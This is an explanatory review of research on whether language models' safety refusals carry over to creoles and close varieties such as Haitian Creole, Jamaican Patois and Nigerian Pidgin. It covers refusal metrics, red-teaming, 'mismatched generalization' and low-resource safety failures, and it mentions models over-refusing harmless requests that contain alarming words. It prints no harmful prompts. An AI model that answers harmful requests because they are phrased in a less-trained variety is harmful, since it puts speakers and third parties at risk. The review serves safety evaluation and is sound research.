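# Whether safety training carries over to creoles and other varieties close to a major language

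## Creoles, close varieties and how models are trained to refuse

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to refuse dangerous requests during safety training, a late stage of their development. The example requests and refusals are mostly in English, but the finished model answers people in many other languages. When refusals learned in one language carry over to another that had little or no safety training, researchers call this safety transfer. A special case is transfer to languages and dialects close to a major language, such as Haitian Creole (close to French), Jamaican Patois and Nigerian Pidgin (close to English), and Afrikaans (close to Dutch).

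Haiti's official languages are Haitian Creole, which all Haitians share, and French, which only a small minority speaks. Suppose two people in Port-au-Prince ask the same chatbot how to bring down a child's fever, one in French and the other in Creole. The Creole speaker may well get a decent answer, partly because so many Creole words come from French. Now suppose both ask for help hurting a neighbour, and the model refuses in French. In Creole, it might also refuse, or it might misunderstand the request and produce something useless. Or it might understand the request well enough to help, and do so, because the French vocabulary helped it learn Creole but its refusals did not carry over from French. The model would then be less safe in a close variety (a creole, dialect or sister language that shares much vocabulary or structure with a well-resourced language) than in a language it barely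 understands.

### Creoles, lexifiers and the continuum

A creole is a native language that grew out of contact between several languages and usually takes most of its vocabulary from one of them, called the lexifier. French is the lexifier of Haitian Creole, and English is the lexifier of Jamaican Patois. *On Language Models for Creoles* (Lent, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2021) follows the traditional account, in which adults with no common language first develop a pidgin, a simplified second language, and the pidgin becomes a creole once their children grow up with it as their main language. Nigerian Pidgin is still called a pidgin although it has native speakers. *Kreyòl-MT* (Shurtz, Dabre and colleagues, 2024), a machine translation project, gives figures from the Ethnologue catalogue of about 4.7 million native speakers and another 120 million who speak it as a second language. The paper's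 table also lists 13 million native speakers for Haitian Creole and 3.1 million for Jamaican Patois.

People who speak the same creole do not all speak it alike. The creole continuum is the range of speech from forms nearest the lexifier, the acrolect, to forms furthest from it, the basilect, with the mesolect between them. Armstrong, Hewitt and Manning (2022), in *JamPatoisNLI*, a Jamaican dataset for testing whether a model can tell that one sentence follows from another, illustrate the range with three versions of one sentence. The basilect version runs:

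*Me a nyam di bickle weh dem gi mi.*

An English reader will probably be lost at *nyam* (eat) and *bickle* (food), though *di*, *dem* and *gi* are recognisably "the", "them" and "give". The *a* before the verb marks an action under way. In the mesolect the two hard words give way to English ones and the grammar stays Jamaican:

*Me a eat di food weh dem gi mi.*

The acrolect version is simply standard English:

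*I'm eating the food that they gave me.*

A test in Jamaican Patois therefore falls somewhere on this range, and one near the acrolect end is almost another test of English. Spelling also varies because no standard way of writing Patois has caught on. Armstrong and colleagues found "I want" written as both *Me wah* and *Mi waa*. A creole's distance from its lexifier can also change. Lent and colleagues mention Krio in Sierra Leone and Pichi in Equatorial Guinea, two similar creoles with English as their lexifier. Krio has drifted towards English, which is spoken alongside it, while Pichi, spoken alongside Spanish, has not.

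Haitian Creole has had an official spelling since 1979. It follows sound and has no silent letters, which hides much of what the language has in common with French. *Li ale travay nan maten*, "he goes to work in the morning", looks foreign to a French reader, but becomes recognizable in the older French-style spelling, *Li aller travail nans matin*. Book is *liv* (French *livre*), fruit is *fwi* (*fruit*), and doctor is *doktè* (*docteur*). Lent and colleagues ran an automatic language identifier over sample sentences. It scored a Nigerian Pidgin sentence at 87% for English, but a Haitian sentence containing *kestion* (*question*) and *lekol* (*l'école*, school) at 3.5% for French. They suggest that the Haitian score could be low because the identifier has a separate category for Haitian Creole, so the score is not an exact measure of how much shared vocabulary the spelling hides. Some resemblances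 are also misleading, such as *frekan*, which comes from the French *fréquent*, "frequent", but means "insolent".

Linguists disagree about how far creoles form a distinct class of languages. Blasi, Michaelis and Haspelmath (2017), in *Grammars are robustly transmitted even during the emergence of creole languages*, compared 48 creoles with 111 other languages on 41 grammatical features. A statistical profile set the creoles apart, but the researchers traced it to ancestry. Most creoles in the sample have Western European lexifiers and West African or other recurring parent languages, and they inherit grammar from both sides. For example, 19 of the 23 creoles with a Romance lexifier such as French put the thing owned before the owner, as French does, compared with 3 of the 24 with a Germanic lexifier such as English.

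Like other critics of Blasi and colleagues, the linguist Sandro Sessarego objected to their choice of features. According to UT News' *How Creole Languages Evolve May Depend on How People Began Using Them*, he found that the selection largely left out the traits that tend to disappear when a creole forms. Bakker (2026), in *Neo-uniformitarianism and creole languages*, goes further and holds that special historical events, including forced displacement and forced labour, produced a special type of language. If Blasi and colleagues are right, ordinary ideas of relatedness apply and a creole should resemble its lexifier in some of its grammar as well as in its words, whereas if Bakker is right, a creole can differ sharply in grammar even from its parent languages.

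### Four ways to measure closeness

Linguistic distance measures how much two languages differ in vocabulary, sound, grammar or descent, and the choice among these matters a lot for creoles.

Shared vocabulary is the most obvious yardstick. Researchers take a list of basic words in each language and score how alike the forms are. Descent is another: *genetic distance* in the widely used URIEL database comes from a family tree of languages, as *Predicting Machine Translation Performance on Low-Resource Languages* (2024) explains. Grammatical distance starts from a list of features for each language (whether the verb comes before the object, for instance), coded as numbers. The distance between two lists *u* and *v* is then usually the cosine distance,

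1 − (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 0 when the two lists have the same pattern and grows as the patterns diverge. Mutual intelligibility, finally, is whether speakers of one language can understand the other without having learned it. It is the hardest of the four to reduce to a number, because it depends on the listener's experience and can be lopsided.

For most languages these measures roughly agree. *A study of conceptual language similarity* (2023) found that grammatical and sound features sorted languages into families about as accurately as word lists did. For creoles, the measures disagree. Haitian Creole's nearest major relative by vocabulary is French, but Shurtz and colleagues place the grammar of both Haitian and Jamaican closer to the Gbe, Kwa and Igboid languages of West Africa than to French or English. *A Layered Grammar Model* (2008) likewise describes French and the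 Caribbean creoles as related mainly through vocabulary, with the creoles sharing grammatical systems that do not come from French. Haitian verbs have a single form, with separate small words for tense, and the article follows the noun (*liv la*, "the book"). French has richer verb endings and agreement, as *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) notes.

Descent gives no clear answer either, because a family tree allows each language one parent and a creole has several. The World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS) avoids the choice by filing creoles under the family "other". Lent, Tatariya and colleagues (2024) criticise this in *CreoleVal*, a set of benchmarks for up to 28 creoles, because studies that sample by family then leave creoles out. Haitian Creole and standard French are separate languages if the test is intelligibility. The average French speaker would not understand *Ki jan ou rele?*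 ("What is your name?"), even though all its words have French roots.

Nigerian Pidgin shows the same split more sharply. Its written form is full of English words, yet when *Ancestor-to-Creole Transfer is Not a Walk in the Park* (2022) computed cosine distances over the WALS features, Nigerian Pidgin was further from its ancestor languages, and from a set of unrelated ones, than nearly all of those languages were from each other. The other creoles in the study showed the same pattern. This fits Bakker's view, but such distances should be read with some caution. *URIEL+* (2024), a revision of the URIEL database, reports that 31% of the languages for which URIEL could compute distances had no grammatical or sound data, and that the software filled the gaps with undocumented default values. A large distance for a little-studied language may therefore partly reflect missing data. Any claim that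 safety weakens or holds "with distance" needs to specify how distance is measured.

### How a model learns to refuse, and in which languages

A developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The trained model can continue almost any text, including instructions for doing harm. Safety training comes afterwards and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, list its usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good answers, some of which are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict which they would prefer, and developers train the first model further to give answers that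 the second scores highly. In red-teaming, people attack the model to find requests that still get a harmful answer. Developers can then write new training examples around those failures and test again, which *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a "break-fix" cycle.

Every step depends on somebody having written requests and answers in a particular language. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment* cites a 2025 survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets, or 78.5%, were in English only. The survey counted public datasets, and companies also hold private ones, so the share used to train a commercial chatbot could differ. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) also describes the existing data as English-centric, in culture as well as in language, and addresses this by generating training examples in 60 languages from a small set of English examples.

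A high-resource language has a lot of text and tools available for training models, and a low-resource language has little of either. Most creoles are low-resource, but not because they lack speakers. Lent, Tatariya and colleagues attribute this to stigma and to some creoles rarely being written. A language without official status has few government documents, schoolbooks or newspapers for developers to collect. They checked the training data of four multilingual models from around 2020. The only creole they found was Haitian Creole, which appeared in the data for two of the models and made up 0.33% of the data for one of them.

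In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 21 safety resources covering Hausa, Swahili and French, chosen as low-, mid- and high-resource languages. They found that gaps in quality, access and subject matter only partly followed resource level. Neither Hausa nor Swahili had any native-language material on self-harm or sexual content, although resource level alone would have predicted somewhat more for Swahili. They also warn that a collection advertised as covering a dozen or more languages often contains far less in any one of them than that number suggests.

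French is a high-resource language, but *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) summarises a survey of nearly 300 safety publications in which even high-resource languages other than English got minimal attention. Most refusal training is in English, the lexifier of Nigerian Pidgin and Jamaican Patois. In French, the lexifier of Haitian Creole, many of a model's refusals may themselves have transferred from English. A good result for Nigerian Pidgin would therefore not necessarily hold for Haitian Creole, even if the two were equally close to their lexifiers.

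### Counting refusals, harm and understanding

In studies of safety transfer, researchers send a model a fixed set of harmful requests in several languages and count the kinds of answer it gives. Most of the measures below follow the definitions of Anyanwu and colleagues. *T* is the number of requests, *R* is the number the model refused, *H* is the number that got a harmful answer, and *U* is the number the model understood, judging by its answers.

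The figures in the table are invented. A model receives the same 100 harmful requests in English, in an English-based creole and in an unrelated low-resource language. In English it refuses 80, answers 8 harmfully and shows that it understood 98. The same three counts are 40, 30 and 90 in the creole, and 2, 4 and 10 in the unrelated language.

| Measure | Formula | English | Creole | Unrelated language |
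|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | *R* / *T* | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Compliance rate | 1 − *R* / *T* | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Harmful response rate | *H* / *T* | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Harm among non-refusals | *H* / (*T* − *R*) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Comprehension rate | *U* / *T* | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Cross-lingual safety gap | *H* / *T* in the language, minus *H* / *T* in English | – | +0.22 | −0.04 |

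Many papers call the harmful response rate the attack success rate. It equals the compliance rate multiplied by the share of non-refusals that are harmful (for the creole, 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30), so it can rise because the model refuses less often, because more of its answers are harmful, or both. In the creole column, most of the increase comes from the model refusing less often.

In the unrelated language, the model "complies" with 98 of 100 requests but gives only 4 harmful answers, a lower rate than in English. This negative gap makes the model look safer, but it understood only 10 of the requests. If all 4 harmful answers were among those 10, the model did harm in 40% of the cases it understood, against about 8% in English. Anyanwu and colleagues therefore insist that a negative gap means little until one has checked comprehension. Comprehension also explains why a close variety can have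 the worst results of all, since the model understands it well enough to give useful answers to harmful requests.

A low comprehension rate beside a high refusal rate is weak evidence that a model failed to understand, because a curt refusal gives a judge little sign of whether the model understood the prompt. In Anyanwu and colleagues' English results, GPT-4o Mini has a refusal rate of 0.47 and a comprehension rate of only 0.50, which is hard to believe of a model working in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused more often (0.69) but scored 0.98 on comprehension, perhaps because it said what it was refusing.

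English is the natural baseline for Nigerian Pidgin, since it is also the lexifier. For Haitian Creole, whose lexifier is French, a gap measured against English combines any safety the model loses between English and French with any it loses between French and Creole. Only a study that also tests French can separate the two.

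## Why closeness might protect a variety and why it might expose it

There is fairly good evidence that closeness to a major language helps a model understand a variety. Armstrong and colleagues found that models learned Jamaican Patois from a few training examples much faster than they learned indigenous languages of the Americas, which have no strong link to a major language. Five of the six models that Anyanwu and colleagues tested understood Nigerian Pidgin better than Yoruba. It is much less clear whether models that understand a variety also refuse harmful requests written in it.

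### How refusals could carry over

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Much of a Jamaican sentence breaks up into tokens the model has learned from English. Armstrong and colleagues analyse a passage about tourists crowding a beach in Negril in which fewer than a third of the words are strictly non-English.

In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) tested how much shared tokens matter. They trained 24 small models, each on English and one other language, and controlled which tokens the two languages had in common. They then trained each model in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it in the other language. With the natural amount of sharing, the English–Spanish model scored 74.6% in Spanish. With no shared tokens it scored 42.7%, where chance is 33.3%. In Swahili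 the score fell from 48.2% to 33.8%, close to chance. Tokens with the same meaning in both languages helped most overall, but tokens with different meanings also helped. That is encouraging for Patois, where *a* looks like the English article but marks an action under way.

Because of its spelling, Haitian Creole shares fewer tokens with French than its vocabulary would suggest, but this may matter less than it seems. *Beyond Literal Token Overlap* (2025) found that the strength of statistical correspondences between different tokens predicted transfer between languages better than the number of identical tokens did. A model that has seen enough Haitian text could learn that *fwi* appears where French has *fruit*.

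*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that models place inputs with similar meanings near one another in their middle layers, whatever their language, and reports signs of this in several models. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that English, French and Chinese share some of Claude's internal features (patterns of activity that stand for a concept).

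Refusals could be attached to these shared meanings. In a study on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it refuses. One test request was for an advertisement recommending two household cleaners together, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. The model will write an advertisement for either cleaner alone, so to refuse it had to work out that combining them was dangerous. The researchers also found features for specific dangers, which feed into features for harmful requests in general. When they derived the features from ordinary training text only, very few had to do with refusal. They suggest that the model learns about many kinds of harm in the first stage of training, and that later training connects them to a general signal that leads to refusal.

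If other models work this way, a Haitian request that reaches the same internal concept as its French equivalent should get the same refusal, even if the safety training contained no Haitian. The step from shared concept to shared refusal is the weak one, because Kallini and colleagues measured reading ability. Their result shows that shared tokens help understanding transfer between languages. Refusals would transfer too only if they depend on meaning.

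### How ability could outrun refusals

The opposing argument is usually called mismatched generalization, a term from Wei and colleagues' *Jailbroken* (2023) for when safety training fails to extend to a domain in which the model is capable. Pretraining text is far more varied than the mostly English safety examples, and Armstrong and colleagues think large web collections probably contain some Patois.

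Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not by itself fix failures of safety training, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they guard. A more capable model will understand more of close varieties such as Patois and Haitian Creole. If its refusals do not carry over to them as quickly, it will become more dangerous in those languages as it improves.

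A model's understanding seems to fade gradually as a variety gets further from the major language. In *Evaluating Large Language Models along Dimensions of Language Variation*, Bafna, Murray and Yarowsky (2024) created artificial relatives of seven languages by changing sounds, word endings and vocabulary by set amounts, then tested the multilingual model BLOOMZ on them. Scores fell roughly in a straight line as the differences grew. Changing content words lowered scores more than changing grammatical words such as articles. Even when all the common endings were altered, the model lost on average only 50–70% of its margin over guessing. Real relatives mostly followed similar trends, though the model did better than expected on a few, such as Occitan, a relative of French, perhaps because its training data included some text in them. *Trans-EnV* (2025) likewise found that models do worse on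 varieties of English the further they are from Standard American English.

Bafna and colleagues left out changes in sentence structure on the grounds that closely related languages seldom differ much in this respect. But creoles often differ in grammar from their lexifiers, the languages that supplied most of their vocabulary, so Bafna and colleagues' curve may be too optimistic for Haitian Creole.

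Refusals of harmful requests can fall steeply in languages with little text online. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, sent harmful and harmless requests to three models in 23 languages, which they grouped by share of a large public collection of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource group, which includes French and Dutch, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the low-resource group, which includes Swahili and Yoruba. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource group. The groups reflect amount of text rather than closeness to a major language, and none of the 23 languages is a creole, so the results are not direct evidence about close varieties.

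Closeness to a major language could also make a variety less safe. According to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, safety training mainly helps in languages with plenty of pretraining text. A creole may have very little text of its own, yet the model may still understand it through its lexifier, the language that supplied most of its vocabulary. The model would then understand harmful requests in the creole about as well as in a high-resource language, but refuse them only as reliably as in a low-resource one.

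### Words, meaning or the language itself

Much of the disagreement is about what in a request triggers a refusal. One candidate is particular words. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reviews several test sets in which models refuse safe requests because of alarming-looking words. Bland wording can have the same effect. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the openly harmful words from harmful requests in training data, leaving only the harmless phrasing. In the model's internal representations, the safe requests it wrongly refused were closer to this leftover phrasing than the safe requests it accepted were. If English phrasing helps trigger refusals, a Patois speaker's requests will lack some of those triggers.

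The second candidate is the meaning of the request, as in the cleaning products example. The third is the identity of the language. A model that saw most of its refusals in English may have learned to associate refusing with English. Aziz and colleagues' results give this some support. They computed an internal signal for harmfulness from ten high-resource languages, and it still separated harmful from harmless requests well in most of the other languages. But harmful requests in the low-resource languages scored lower on the signal, often below the level associated with refusal, and the model often answered them. Poorer understanding could also lower the scores, so the result does not prove that the identity of the language itself matters.

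The table sets out what each candidate predicts for refusals of harmful requests that the model has understood.

| Refusal depends on | Haitian Creole | Patois near English | Patois far from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Weak, because the spelling hides French words and most training examples were in English | About as strong as in English | Patchy, depending on whether the alarming word is still English |
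| Meaning | About as strong as in French | About as strong as in English | About as strong as in English |
| Identity of the language | Weak, if the model recognises Haitian as a separate language | About as strong as in English, because the text passes for English | Weak, once the text no longer passes for English |

All three accounts predict the same result for Patois near English, so good results there cannot distinguish between them. Haitian Creole is more informative because only the meaning account predicts strong refusals, but it does not distinguish the word account from the language account. A basilect sentence that keeps its one alarming word in English would help separate those two, because refusals should persist if they depend on words and weaken if they depend on the language. Harmless requests also test the word account. If words trigger refusals, a model should wrongly refuse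 harmless requests in Patois near English as it does in English, as well as correctly refusing harmful ones.

Closeness may well both protect a variety and expose it. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) describes the transfer of the internal refusal signal as "graded rather than binary".

### A simple model of understanding and refusal

Three quantities are enough to show how closeness could work either way. Let *c* be the chance that the model understands a harmful request, *r* the chance that it refuses once it has understood, and *h* the chance that an answer it does not refuse is harmful. Assume for now that a request it misunderstands never leads to a harmful answer. The harmful response rate, written *H*/*T* in the earlier table, is then

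*U* = *c*(1 − *r*)*h*.

(*U* here stands for "unsafe" and is a rate, not the earlier count of understood requests.)

Now suppose that *c* and *r* both change as a variety gets closer to a major language, while *h* stays fixed. Writing *c*′ and *r*′ for their rates of change with closeness, the product rule gives

*U*′ = *h*[*c*′(1 − *r*) − *c* *r*′].

This is positive when *c*′(1 − *r*) is larger than *c* *r*′. Dividing both sides by *c*(1 − *r*), which is positive as long as the model understands something and does not refuse everything, gives the condition for harm to rise with closeness:

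*c*′/*c* > *r*′/(1 − *r*).

Harmful answers increase if the percentage growth in understanding is larger than the percentage fall in the share of understood requests that get past refusal. For example, if moving slightly closer to the major language raises understanding by 10% and cuts that share by 5%, harmful answers go up by about 4.5%.

When the model barely understands a language, a small gain in understanding is a large percentage gain, so the left side tends to be larger. Near the major language, the model has little understanding left to gain, and any further improvement in refusals lowers *U*. Harm can therefore peak in between, as in the table below, which uses invented numbers and sets *h* to 1.

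| | *c* | *r* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant language | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Close variety | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Standard language | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The model understands the close variety 8.5 times as well as the distant language, but the share of harmful requests it does not refuse falls only from 1 to 0.65. It understands the standard language about a sixth better than the close variety, and there the share falls to 0.10.

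If *r* is instead 0.88 for the close variety and everything else stays the same, its harmful response rate becomes 0.85 × 0.12, or about 0.10, and the peak disappears. All three rates are then about the same, although the distant language's rate is low only because the model does not understand what people ask. A fairly small drop in *r* is enough to bring the peak back. With *r* at 0.80, ten points below the standard language, the close variety's rate is 0.17, well above the other two.

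The harmful response rate can peak even when refusals lag only slightly behind understanding. Suppose that *r* is always nine-tenths of *c*. The standard language, with *c* at 0.99, then has a harmful response rate of about 0.11, while a variety with *c* at 0.50 has a rate of 0.50 × 0.55, or about 0.28. To be as safe as the standard language, a close variety needs nearly the same refusal rate, not just refusals in proportion to its understanding.

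### What each view expects to see

If closeness protects, the model should refuse harmful requests about as often in the close variety as in its lexifier. The harmful response rate would then rise gradually towards the lexifier's level as understanding improves, but never exceed it. If closeness exposes, the rate should be higher in the close variety than in both the lexifier and a distant language. That result would be quite strong evidence of exposure. A model presumably understands the close variety no better than the lexifier, so the extra harm would have to come from weaker refusals.

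A low rate in the close variety is harder to interpret. A weak model with *c* at 0.15 and *r* at 0.35 has a harmful response rate of about 0.10, the same as the standard language in the example, even though its refusals are poor. A better test is to estimate *c* separately, for instance with harmless questions of similar difficulty in the same variety, and then count refusals only among the harmful requests the model understood. It would also help to test models of increasing ability. On the exposure view, the harmful response rate in Patois should rise as models get better at Patois, at least until refusals catch up. On the protection view, it should level off near the English rate.

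### Where the model is too simple

Understanding is rarely all or nothing. Bafna and colleagues had BLOOMZ translate 70 sentences into English from Awadhi, a close relative of Hindi. It got 27 right and 17 partly right, and the rest were garbled or broken, or contained invented material. A single value of *c* cannot represent the 17 partly right translations. In another of their tests, the model read an altered Indonesian sentence saying that a couple might make an adoption plan for their baby, and translated it as the couple deciding to adopt one. The translation kept the topic but reversed the couple's role. A similar error could hide the intent of a harmful request or make an innocent question look sinister. Patois has its own small words that strongly affect a sentence's meaning, such as *nuh* ("not") and *cyaa* ("can't").

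Partial understanding also makes *h* hard to hold fixed, since a muddled answer is less likely to be usable. If *h* rises with closeness too, the condition for growing harm becomes

*c*′/*c* + *h*′/*h* > *r*′/(1 − *r*),

which is easier to meet. The peak would then move closer to the major language, into the range where many creole speakers actually write.

The model's single *r* is an average, and it may hide a lot of variation for harms that are specific to a culture. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, had native speakers of four African languages rewrite literal translations of harmful questions so that they sounded local. In Hausa and Twi, the local versions generally produced less of the English refusal signal than the literal ones, though in one model the local Amharic versions produced more. A Haitian request might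 draw on an insult or a rumour that nobody in France would recognise. Even perfect transfer from French would not help there, because the French safety training does not cover such requests.

Models also refuse things they have not understood. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, found that refusal rates reached their ceiling in every version of the model, including one with no safety tuning, which looked safe because it could not write fluent Hausa. The study concludes that safety training passes on the boundary between what to answer and what to refuse more easily than the language skill needed to apply it. That is close to the opposite of mismatched generalization, but the refusal rates cannot establish it because the untuned model reached the same ceiling.

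In Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, some features that lead the model to reply that it cannot answer are active by default, and a familiar subject switches them off. Unfamiliar words in a creole might leave these features on, but this is a guess, because the study tested the names of unknown people.

Refusals of this kind do not change *U* in the model, because a misunderstood request does no harm whether or not it is refused, but they can distort an estimate of *r*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a language model understands half of the harmful requests in a creole, and that it refuses 20% of the requests it understands and 40% of those it does not. Its overall refusal rate is 0.30, and dividing that by the comprehension rate of 0.50 gives an *r* of 0.60, three times the true value.

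## Experiments on ability: what models understand of creoles

Since about 2021, researchers have used harmless tasks to test how much of a creole a model understands, mostly to help build translators and other tools for creole speakers. They have usually tested BERT, RoBERTa and their multilingual versions, small language models from around 2018 to 2020 that label text and do not hold conversations. The scores are a poor guide to how well a chatbot of 2026 reads Haitian Creole. But the researchers knew roughly which languages each model had trained on, so they could see how much of a creole a model picks up from related languages.

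### Reading Jamaican Patois after training in English

Armstrong and colleagues built their Jamaican dataset from 650 pairs of sentences. Patois speakers had already written the first sentence of each pair, about 97% of the time on Twitter. Armstrong, a native speaker, wrote the second so that it followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The models learned the task from a large English collection and then labelled 200 Patois pairs, either with no Patois examples (zero-shot testing) or after training on about 250. A model that always gave the most common label would score 33.5%.

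| Model | No examples | About 250 examples |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, English only | 56.0% | 66.2% |
| BERT, multilingual | 50.0% | 65.3% |
| RoBERTa, English only | 67.5% | 76.5% |
| XLM-R (multilingual RoBERTa) | 56.0% | 75.2% |
| Best average on five indigenous languages of the Americas | 42.0% | 49.2% |

The indigenous languages in the last row were absent from the models' training text and unrelated to anything in it. Models scored 25 points higher on Patois than on these languages with no examples, and 27 points higher after 250. Armstrong and colleagues warn that the two test sets may differ in difficulty, but only a very large difference would explain a gap of that size.

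With no Patois examples, the English-only RoBERTa beat its multilingual counterpart by 11.5 points. The multilingual model's training text included some West African languages of the kind that helped form Patois, but this gave it no visible advantage. Any ability the models had in Patois at the start seems to have come from English.

They still did much worse on Patois than on English. Armstrong and colleagues only used models of this type that scored above 86% on English pairs, so the best one scored at least 18 points lower on Patois with no examples and nearly 10 points lower with 250. Some of that gap may be because tweets are harder to read than the English test material.

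A smaller experiment suggests where the errors come from. The researchers took six sentence pairs the models had got wrong and rewrote them in stages from Patois to English. In one pair, the first sentence is *Any day mi master LumaFusion, mi lef my work* (LumaFusion is a video editor), and the second says that the writer will quit as soon as they are good with it. Three trained copies of BERT all called this a contradiction. Changing a *mi* to *I* in each sentence made no difference. Changing the verbs to *leaving* and *quitting* corrected all three copies, although *wid* and another *mi* remained. In five of the six pairs, the models reached the right answer before the text was fully English. Six hand-picked failures cannot show how common such errors are, but a single verb was enough to make the models reverse the meaning, and in a harmful request the verb will often describe the harmful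 act.

### Stories, facts and matching sentences

For *CreoleVal*, Lent and colleagues hired translators to put 30 children's stories and 120 multiple-choice questions into Haitian and Mauritian Creole, which both take most of their vocabulary from French. After training on the English stories, multilingual BERT answered 63.3% of the questions correctly in English, 51.6% in Haitian and 49.1% in Mauritian, where guessing would give 25%. The two creole scores differ by only three questions, although the model's original training data included Haitian Wikipedia and no Mauritian. Its training on French probably helped with both creoles.

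XLM-R scored 45.0% in English and 43.3% in Mauritian. This small gap is weak evidence of transfer because the model did the task poorly even in English, so it had little ability to lose. A small gap between a creole and English is impressive only if the model does well in English.

The translators also made a second Haitian version that replaced unfamiliar details with local ones. For example, an ice cream truck became a *machann fresko*, a cart selling shaved ice. XLM-R answered five more of the 120 questions correctly on the local version, while multilingual BERT did slightly worse, so the local details had no clear effect.

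Models did much worse at picking out facts. They had to name the relation between two things in a Wikipedia sentence, such as "capital of" in *Talin i kapitol bilong Estonia*. That sentence is in Tok Pisin, an English-based creole of Papua New Guinea. The set-up with the best creole average scored 59.6 out of 100 in English, 27.0 in Patois and 23.6 in Tok Pisin. Another set-up scored 76.2 in English and 15.7 in Patois. These figures are rough because there were only 97 sentences per creole, but the set-up that was better in English was no better in Patois, which is also English-based.

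Lent and colleagues also collected results on how well models match a creole sentence to its English translation without training for the task. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

| Creole | Main source of vocabulary | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R | mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haitian | French | 23.9 | 18.5 | 37.9 |
| Guadeloupean | French | 12.8 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Papiamento | Portuguese and Spanish | 22.4 | 6.1 | 15.9 |
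| Jamaican Patois | English | 19.9 | 9.6 | 10.3 |
| Tok Pisin | English | 7.2 | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Sango | Ngbandi (Central Africa) | 5.7 | 2.1 | 7.3 |

Sango has no European lexifier and comes last or nearly last throughout, as expected if closeness to a major language helps. But Tok Pisin does hardly any better, despite its English vocabulary. Its spelling makes some of that vocabulary harder to recognize (*bilong* is "belong"), and much of its grammar comes from Oceanic languages.

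Haitian and Guadeloupean Creole both have French as their lexifier, but mT5 matched Haitian more than five times as often as Guadeloupean. Haitian was in mT5's training text, and a small amount of text in a creole may help more than a large amount in its lexifier. That can't be the whole explanation, because XLM-R was trained on neither creole and also did much better in Haitian. The Haitian test sentences may be easier.

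### Lexifier or substrate

A creole's substrate is made up of the languages its first speakers brought with them. For Haitian Creole, these include Fon and other West African languages. To teach a model a creole, a developer could add text from the lexifier, the substrate or both, and researchers have tried to find out which works best.

Lent and colleagues (2021) took BERT, which had been trained on English, and trained it further on either creole text alone or the same creole text plus text in its parent languages (French, Yoruba and Spanish for Haitian). They then hid a word in each test sentence and measured how often the model predicted it correctly. For Haitian, accuracy was 18.8% before further training, 68.1% after training on the mixture and 73.2% after training on Haitian alone. Training on the creole alone was also more accurate than the mixture by 10 points in Nigerian Pidgin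 and by 7 in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore.

Part of that advantage may be due to the design. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the Haitian-only model went through its 8,192 Haitian sentences about four times as often as the model trained on the mixture. When Lent and colleagues tested the models on practical tasks, adding the parent languages made no measurable difference. At finding names in Nigerian Pidgin text, for instance, the two versions scored 87.9 and 88.0.

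*Ancestor-to-Creole Transfer is Not a Walk in the Park* describes a harsher test, in which the researchers trained very small models from scratch on Bible text in four languages and tested them on a creole that was not among them. The Haitian model learned from French, Fon, Spanish and Igbo, and the Nigerian Pidgin model from English, Hausa, Yoruba and Portuguese. Control models learned from Afrikaans, Cherokee, Hungarian and Quechua. The measure was perplexity,

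exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each of the *n* hidden words. Lower is better. As the models learned the ancestor languages, perplexity on the creoles went up.

The researchers then kept training for five days, far past the point where the models had begun to memorise their text. Perplexity on the creoles eventually fell, but it fell in the control models too, so the fall had nothing to do with ancestry. It was also of no practical use, since the late versions were worse than the earlier ones at finding names in Nigerian Pidgin.

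This seems to contradict the Jamaican results, but the experiment was probably too small to show much transfer of any kind. When the researchers ran the same test on Spanish, with French, Italian, Portuguese and Romanian as the training languages, and on Danish with its close relatives, perplexity improved only slightly before it got worse. Guessing the exact hidden word is also a hard test for a close variety. A model that knows English can work out the gist of a sentence about *di food* without being able to supply *nyam* or *bickle*. The controls are imperfect too, since Afrikaans is Germanic, like English, and so somewhat related to Nigerian Pidgin.

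Other work does not settle which parent matters more. *African Substrates Rather than European Lexifiers to Augment African-Diaspora Creole Translation* builds on the structural similarity of Haitian and Jamaican to African languages, and its title favors the substrate. In *CreoleVal*, Lent and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Swedish to be the best language from which to transfer part-of-speech labels to Nigerian Pidgin, ahead of English and Portuguese.

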